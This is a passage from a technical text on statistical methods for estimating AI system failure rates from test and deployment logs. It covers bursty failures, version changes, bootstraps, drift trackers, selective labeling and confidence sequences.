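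When failures come in long bursts, even a long clean log can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time, in bursts averaging 1,000 episodes, has about a 97% chance of producing a clean log of 2,000 episodes. Salako and Zhao (2022) study this problem for safety-critical software in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, using the same kind of two-state chain as the running log. They find that a clean test can sometimes justify less confidence in the software than a test with some failures. One reason may be that isolated failures, unlike a clean test, are evidence against long bursts.

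A low failure rate per episode can also mean many failures in deployment. At a rate of 0.15%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent episodes is 78%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing several milestones. In one example with four milestones, the agent failed all ten tests at each one. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results put the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

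### More restarts instead of longer runs

More independent runs usually provide better evidence than longer ones. Suppose some runs have a hidden fault, such as a bad server configuration, that would cause at least one failure during the run. The same 2,000 clean episodes then give these limits:

| Independent runs | Episodes per run | 95% upper limit on the share of runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
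| 1 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 400 | 45% |
| 20 | 100 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.0% |

Doubling the length of the 100 runs would leave the last limit at 3.0%, while doubling their number would lower it to 1.5%.

The restarts have to be independent. Kaur's standard for repeating a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, is to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. For an agent, this means clearing its memory and files. Restarting on the same server would not reveal a fault that affects only other servers, so the developer should also test at separate sites with different machines and users.

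Short runs can miss failures that take time to develop, such as errors that build up in an agent's memory. If the deployed agent will run for 500 episodes between resets, 100 runs of 20 episodes would provide little evidence about its behavior after episode 20. The developer should first make each run as long as a typical deployment, then use the remaining budget for more runs.

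## Deployment logs: drift, cycles and version changes

Evaluators cannot control a deployment log the way test designers control when runs start and what they share. Providers change the model or its prompts, servers fail, and the mix of users shifts. These changes make the log nonstationary, so an interval for a single failure rate can exclude every rate the system ever had.

### What changes during a deployment

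Software updates can change an AI system while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about a coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes:

| Dates | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default reasoning effort | Users who kept the default |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
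| April 16 to April 20 | A prompt instruction to write less | Three models, one of them new |

The changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline because they overlapped and affected different parts of the traffic. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. A broader set later showed that the prompt change caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Server faults can have the same effect. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one of three bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 sent requests to the wrong type of server. This bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, and later 16%. If misrouted requests failed 30% of the time and others 5%, the overall failure rate would have risen from 5.2% to 9%. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong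 server. Failures from such a fault cluster by user as well as by time.

The published dates of a fault can change as the provider investigates. Anthropic's incident report of September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults, which affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the later postmortem also dates corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 to August 25–28. An evaluator who relied on the first report would have treated those days as normal for both Opus models.

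Outages, like rate limits, leave some requests incomplete, and the evaluator must decide how to score them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a routing mistake that dropped requests for 78 minutes. In a log of 2,000 episodes spread evenly over four weeks, about four would fall in such an outage. Counting them as failures would raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points.

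Daily and weekly cycles, like those measured in GPT-4o's physics scores, also break stationarity. Anthropic denies that it lowers model quality when demand is high, but heavy demand can still cause failures. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that in January 2026, too little capacity led to errors and slow responses for almost an hour and a half. An agent working under a time limit would have failed more often during that period, even if every completed answer was as good as usual.

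The failure rate can also change even if the system stays the same. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 11% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from 10% to 70%, the failure rate rises from 2% to 8%.

Users' reactions to failures can also distort the failure rate. If 5% of first attempts fail, users retry until they succeed, and each retry fails half the time, then every 100 tasks produce on average 110 episodes and 10 failures. The failure rate is then 9.1% per episode, compared with 5% for first attempts. If the users with the most failures leave instead, the recorded rate falls even though the system has not improved.

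Evaluators often learn the outcome only for cases that a monitor flags or a user reports, so a change in the number of reported failures may reflect a change in reporting. Anthropic found the first complaints in March 2026 hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Two failure rates in one log

Suppose a log contains 2,000 independent episodes, and the failure probability is 2% in the first half and 8% in the second. The log records 20 failures in the first half and 80 in the second, for an overall rate of 5%. The evaluator does not know about the change and draws one exponential weight for each block of 50 episodes.

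The interval follows from the variance formula for block weights:

1. Within each half, the block means vary by chance. The variance of a block mean is 0.02 × 0.98/50 in the first half and 0.08 × 0.92/50 in the second, or 0.00093 on average.
2. The two halves lie 3 points below and above the overall mean, which adds 0.03², or 0.0009.
3. The sum is 0.00183. Measuring deviations from the log's own mean reduces it to 0.00181.
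4. Dividing by the number of blocks plus one, 41, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.66 points.
5. The 95% interval is about 5% ± 1.3 points, or 3.7% to 6.3%.

This interval excludes both the old rate of 2% and the current rate of 8%. It is also wider than necessary for the average of the two rates. The overall failure share has a standard error of √(0.0466/2,000), or 0.48 percentage points, where 0.0466 is the average variance of one score, so an interval of 4.1% to 5.9% would be enough.

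Longer blocks make the excess width worse:

| Block length | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| 20 | 3.9% to 6.1% |
| 50 | 3.7% to 6.3% |
| 200 | 3.0% to 7.0% |

A change in the rate causes the widening here, so longer blocks will not fix it, although such widening usually means that the blocks are still too short.

The autocorrelations would not reveal the change either, because the difference between the halves produces an autocorrelation of only 0.019 at short lags, which is less than the estimation error of 0.022. Comparing the halves' failure rates is much more informative, since they differ by 6 points, more than six times the standard error of 0.97.

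### The average, the current rate and next month's rate

An evaluator of a changing system has to decide which failure rate the interval is for. The average over the window describes how much harm occurred, for example for an incident report. A user deciding whether to rely on the system today needs the current rate, and a developer planning staff for next month needs a forecast. For the log with two rates, the answers are very different:

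| Target | Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the window | Episodes are independent | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| Rate now | Constant since the known change | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| Failure share in the next 1,000 episodes | The current rate continues | 5.6% to 10.4% |

The last interval is wider than the second because it includes chance variation in the new episodes as well as uncertainty about the current rate. It still leaves out the risk of another update. A single log with one change contains almost no information about how often changes happen or how large they are.

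Several past months provide some. Suppose the last five monthly failure rates were 2%, 2.5%, 4%, 3.5% and 8%. Their mean is 4% and their standard deviation s is 2.4 points. If months vary independently around a fixed average and are roughly normal, the prediction interval for the next one is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5)

With t = 2.78 for five months, this gives 4% ± 7.2 points, or 0% to about 11%. More episodes in each month would barely narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between months.

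If the rate drifts gradually, the evaluator can estimate the current rate from the most recent w episodes. A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes out-of-date episodes. For a rate near p that changes by β per episode, the expected squared error is about

p(1 − p)/w + (βw/2)²

These models are called locally stationary because they treat the series as nearly stationary over short stretches. If the rate is near 5% and rises by one percentage point per 1,000 episodes, the estimate's error is smallest with a window of about 980 episodes. But that window's average lags half a point behind the current rate, so a nominal 95% interval covers the current rate only 89% of the time. A 500-episode window raises coverage to 94% but makes the interval about 40% wider. An evaluator who wants a valid interval should therefore use a shorter window than one who wants the most accurate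 estimate.

### What theory allows when the series changes

Some bootstraps, such as the wild tapered block bootstrap (Hounyo, 2014), remain valid when the variance of the scores changes over time. This method centers the scores, divides them into overlapping blocks, and shrinks the values near each block's ends. It then multiplies each whole block by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 and adds the overlapping blocks together. The result resembles the dependent wild bootstrap.

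Hounyo proves that this works for a mean when scores have different variances and dependence fades fast enough. The block length L must grow more slowly than √n. But if the expected scores also change, the estimated long-run variance includes an extra term, which is roughly

L × average squared deviation of the expected scores from their overall mean

In the log with two rates, the extra term is 50 × 0.0009 = 0.045. It nearly doubles the correct variance of 0.0466, which explains the excess width of the intervals.

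The method needs this term to shrink to zero as the log grows. Hounyo describes the condition as allowing breaks in the mean, but it allows only breaks that are small or brief compared with the log. A permanent jump of fixed size violates it, because L keeps growing. A short fault has little effect. For example, if the failure rate rises by 4 points for one day in a 28-day log, blocks of 50 overstate the variance by about 6% and the interval's width by about 3%.

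Robustness to changes in variance when the mean is constant is of limited use for failure rates, because the variance of a 0-or-1 score is p(1 − p) and can't change unless the failure rate p does. The clustering of failures can still change while the rate stays constant. This robustness is more useful for calibration residuals, because a calibrated system's residuals always average zero but their variance changes with the stated probabilities.

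*A Wild Bootstrap for Dependent Data* (Hounyo, 2021) presents another wild bootstrap, which is robust to changing variance and works for smooth functions of means. It improves on the normal approximation only for stationary series. The paper's simulations show that the theory can overstate accuracy for short logs. With 200 observations from a stationary series with moderate dependence, the new method's best coverage was 93.2% against a target of 95%, compared with 91.3% for ordinary overlapping blocks. When the size of the random shocks instead varied sixfold in a repeating 12-step pattern, every method's coverage was generally further from 95%.

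Regressing failures on calendar time or on an indicator for the new version is harder, because these variables follow a fixed pattern instead of varying at random. According to Hounyo's summary, Nordman and Lahiri (2012) found that common block bootstraps often give invalid variances in such regressions. They proposed an extra step that randomizes the blocks to balance the unequal influence of different episodes. An evaluator comparing two versions can avoid the problem by estimating each version's rate and variance separately. For the log with two rates, this gives a difference of 6 ± 1.9 points.

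### Why breaks resemble long memory

A log with occasional jumps can look as if it has long memory, because even episodes far apart tend to have the same rate. Diebold and Inoue showed this in *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001) for several models in which changes are rare.

A log that switches between a low and a high failure rate can resemble one with long memory. Suppose a log of n episodes switches about √n times. Each stretch then lasts about √n episodes, and the variance of the total number of failures grows like n × √n. Long memory of order d makes this variance grow like n^(1 + 2d), so the switching log behaves like one with d = 1/4. This calculation assumes that switches become rarer as n grows. If the switching probability stays fixed, the resemblance disappears once a log is long enough to contain many switches.

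The distinction between long memory and a version change matters most for predictions. With long memory, the failure rate should drift slowly back toward its long-run average, whereas after a version change it may stay at 8% until someone changes the system again. Subtracting each segment's mean removes the effect of breaks, but it also removes some genuine long memory. Dated release notes are therefore better evidence of a break than the shape of the autocorrelations.

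The interval from the same log may need to be much wider if the target is the average over many future versions. Suppose every episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching the failure rate between 2% and 8%. If the failure share over 2,000 episodes is used to estimate the long-run rate of 5%, its standard error is about 1.9 points. Blocks of 50 gave a standard error of 0.66 points, which is too large for the average over the window but far too small for the long-run rate. The interval from large-variance weighting, 5% ± 6.4 points when centered on the plain mean, contains both 2% and 8% but is too wide to distinguish them.

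### How current trackers handle change

Some developers now test deployed models repeatedly to detect changes. MarginLab, an independent group, runs Claude Code on 50 software tasks every day and combines the results by week and month. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker treats runs as independent attempts with the same chance of success (Bernoulli trials). A change is statistically significant only if it exceeds 13.8 percentage points with 50 runs, 4.8 with 350 or 2.3 with 1,400.

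The assumption can make these thresholds either too high or too low. They can be too high if the same 50 tasks run every day, because differences in task difficulty then add no noise to a comparison between days. If those differences account for half of the variance, a daily threshold of 9.8 points would suffice. Shared server conditions can make the thresholds too low. If such conditions also shift all scores in a given week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, the monthly threshold would have to be about 3.5 points. This applies if the tracker is meant to detect changes in the model itself. If it is meant to detect any change in the service, the weekly shifts are among the changes it should detect.

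A daily tracker of this size could easily have missed some known problems. The prompt change of April 2026 lasted four days, which gives 200 runs and a threshold of about 7 points, but Anthropic measured a drop of only 3% in its evaluation. Daily testing also produces false alarms. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent tests, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%.

To reduce noise, the LiveNerf project screened 2,336 questions and kept 78 that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes answered correctly and sometimes missed (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The final change was −1.5 points with a standard error of 1.8. If each question ran once a day and all answers were independent with the same chance of success, the standard error would be 2.5. The actual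 standard error is probably smaller because the project reused the same questions.

LiveNerf reports no significant degradation, but the 95% interval for the last change runs from −5.0 to 2.0 points, so a moderate decline is still possible. The score is also a poor estimate of ordinary performance because it is based on selected questions. On the full set, the model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt.

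Another approach is to look for the moment of change. aistupidlevel.info (2026) applies the Page-Hinkley test to daily results and reported no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5 as of November 13, after about 50 days. For failures, this test subtracts the usual rate and an allowance from each result and adds the difference to a running total. The total cannot fall below zero, and passing a threshold triggers an alarm. With a usual rate of 2%, an allowance of 3 points and a threshold of 5, the test would take about 170 episodes to detect the change to 8%.

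Bursts can trigger this alarm without any lasting change. In the running log, where the usual failure rate is 5%, six failures in a row are enough to exceed the same threshold, and about two bursts per log are that long. Averaging results by day reduces the problem if bursts are much shorter than a day.

Composite scores add the difficulty of combining sources. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) score 50 agents using 18 signals, such as benchmark results, downloads and comments on social media. They resampled the signal data 1,000 times and report that no top-20 agent's median score shifted by more than 0.018. The median of the resamples can stay near the original score even when the interval is wide, so a stable median is weak evidence of low uncertainty. If the resampling treats signals as independent, it omits their covariances. For example, a new release might raise downloads and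 online discussion in the same week. Resampling whole weeks for all signals together would preserve this correlation.

### Splitting, matching and reweighting

If the evaluator knows when the system changed, the simplest remedy is to split the log there. To estimate the current rate, the evaluator can use only the latest segment. To estimate the average over the window, the evaluator can draw block weights as usual but rescale them so that each segment keeps its original share of the total weight. In the log with two rates, this removes the difference between the halves from the variance, and blocks of 50 give an interval of about 4.1% to 5.9%.

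This method assumes that the dates are right and that the rate is stable within each segment. Frequent changes leave little data in each segment. If 2,000 episodes were spread evenly from March 4 to April 20, 2026, the three days between the first two fixes would contain only about 130. At a failure rate of 5%, an interval from those days would extend 3.8 percentage points either side of the estimate. The evaluator should also separate sessions that had been idle from the others, since the caching bug affected only those.

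An evaluator who does not know when the version changed can try every split and choose the one with the largest difference. Chance often produces a sizable difference at some split, so the threshold must be stricter. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the log, the difference must exceed about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The change from 2% to 8% easily exceeds this threshold.

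When the failure rate follows a regular cycle, each block should cover one or more whole cycles. Suppose a log covers 20 days, with 50 episodes each night at a failure rate of 2% and 50 each day at 8%. If each block of 50 covers one night or one day, the blocks have the same expected means as in the log with one permanent change, so the interval is again 3.7% to 6.3%. Blocks of 100 each contain one night and one day, so they all have an expected mean of 5%. The interval is then about 4.1% to 5.9%, or 4.0% to 6.0% with the Student's t correction for having only 20 blocks.

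Whole-cycle blocks require the cycle to stay the same and the log to contain enough repetitions of it. A weekly cycle needs blocks of one week, so a three-month log has only about 13 blocks. If faults last longer than a cycle, each block should cover several cycles, which leaves even fewer blocks.

When the mix of users or tasks changes, the evaluator can estimate a rate for each group and combine the rates using a fixed mix. For the agent that fails on 1% of easy tasks and 11% of hard ones, a fixed share of 40% hard tasks gives a failure rate of 5% in both periods, correctly showing that the agent did not change. The method works only if the groups capture the relevant differences. If the hard tasks also became harder, the standardized rate would still rise.

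Selective labeling calls for a different kind of weight. Each labeled episode counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being labeled. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and reviewers label all of them and a random 5% of the rest:

| Group | Conversations | Labeled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
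| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The estimated failure rate is 300/10,000, or 3%. The unweighted failure rate is 21% among labeled conversations and 40% among flagged ones. If conversations are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 2.1% to 3.9%. Most of its width comes from the five failures that the monitor missed, because each represents 20 conversations.

To combine inverse-probability weighting with a random-weighting bootstrap, the evaluator multiplies each labeled conversation's inverse labeling probability by the random weight of its time block, then divides by the sum of these products. The labeling probabilities must be known and above zero. If reviewers label only flagged conversations, the same data are compatible with any failure rate from 2%, if all unflagged conversations succeeded, to 97%, if they all failed. Bootstrapping the flagged conversations cannot reduce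 this uncertainty.

### Confidence sequences for a changing average

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each new episode, and with 95% probability every interval in the sequence contains its target. The evaluator can therefore check the log every day and stop whenever the result is clear. Ordinary intervals lose their stated coverage when they are checked repeatedly.

The target can also change over time. After n episodes, it is the average of q_1 to q_n, where q_t is the probability that episode t fails given everything that happened before it. The errors y_t − q_t are uncorrelated even if the failure rate drifts, by the martingale argument used for calibration residuals, so the evaluator does not need a block length.

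Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed a large-sample version in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021). If s is the standard deviation of the scores so far, the half-width after n episodes is

s × √[ 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln(√(nρ² + 1)/0.05) ]

The constant ρ, which the evaluator chooses in advance, determines the log length at which the sequence is most efficient. With ρ² = 0.004, that length is about 2,000 episodes, and the half-width at that point is 3.0 × s/√n instead of 1.96 × s/√n. Allowing checks at any time therefore makes the interval about 55% wider.

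In the log with two rates, the interval is about 0.6% to 3.4% after 1,000 episodes and 3.5% to 6.5% after 2,000. Both intervals contain their targets, 2% and 5%, but the second doesn't contain the current rate of 8%. To track the current rate, the evaluator has to start a new sequence after each known change.

The target also differs from the long-run rate when failures come in bursts. If the running log happens to contain unusually many bursts, its average q_t is above the long-run 5%, and the sequence is designed to contain that average. This suits an evaluator who wants to describe the risk during one period, but generalizing to other periods still requires block weights or a similar method to account for the correlation.

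Choe and Ramdas apply the same idea to calibration in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021). They track the average difference between two forecasters' scores without assuming that outcomes are stationary or independent. For the two forecasters compared earlier on the running log, the formula above gives a Brier score difference of 0.012 ± 0.008 after 2,000 episodes. Even after checking every day, the evaluator can conclude that the forecaster using the last outcome did better over that period.
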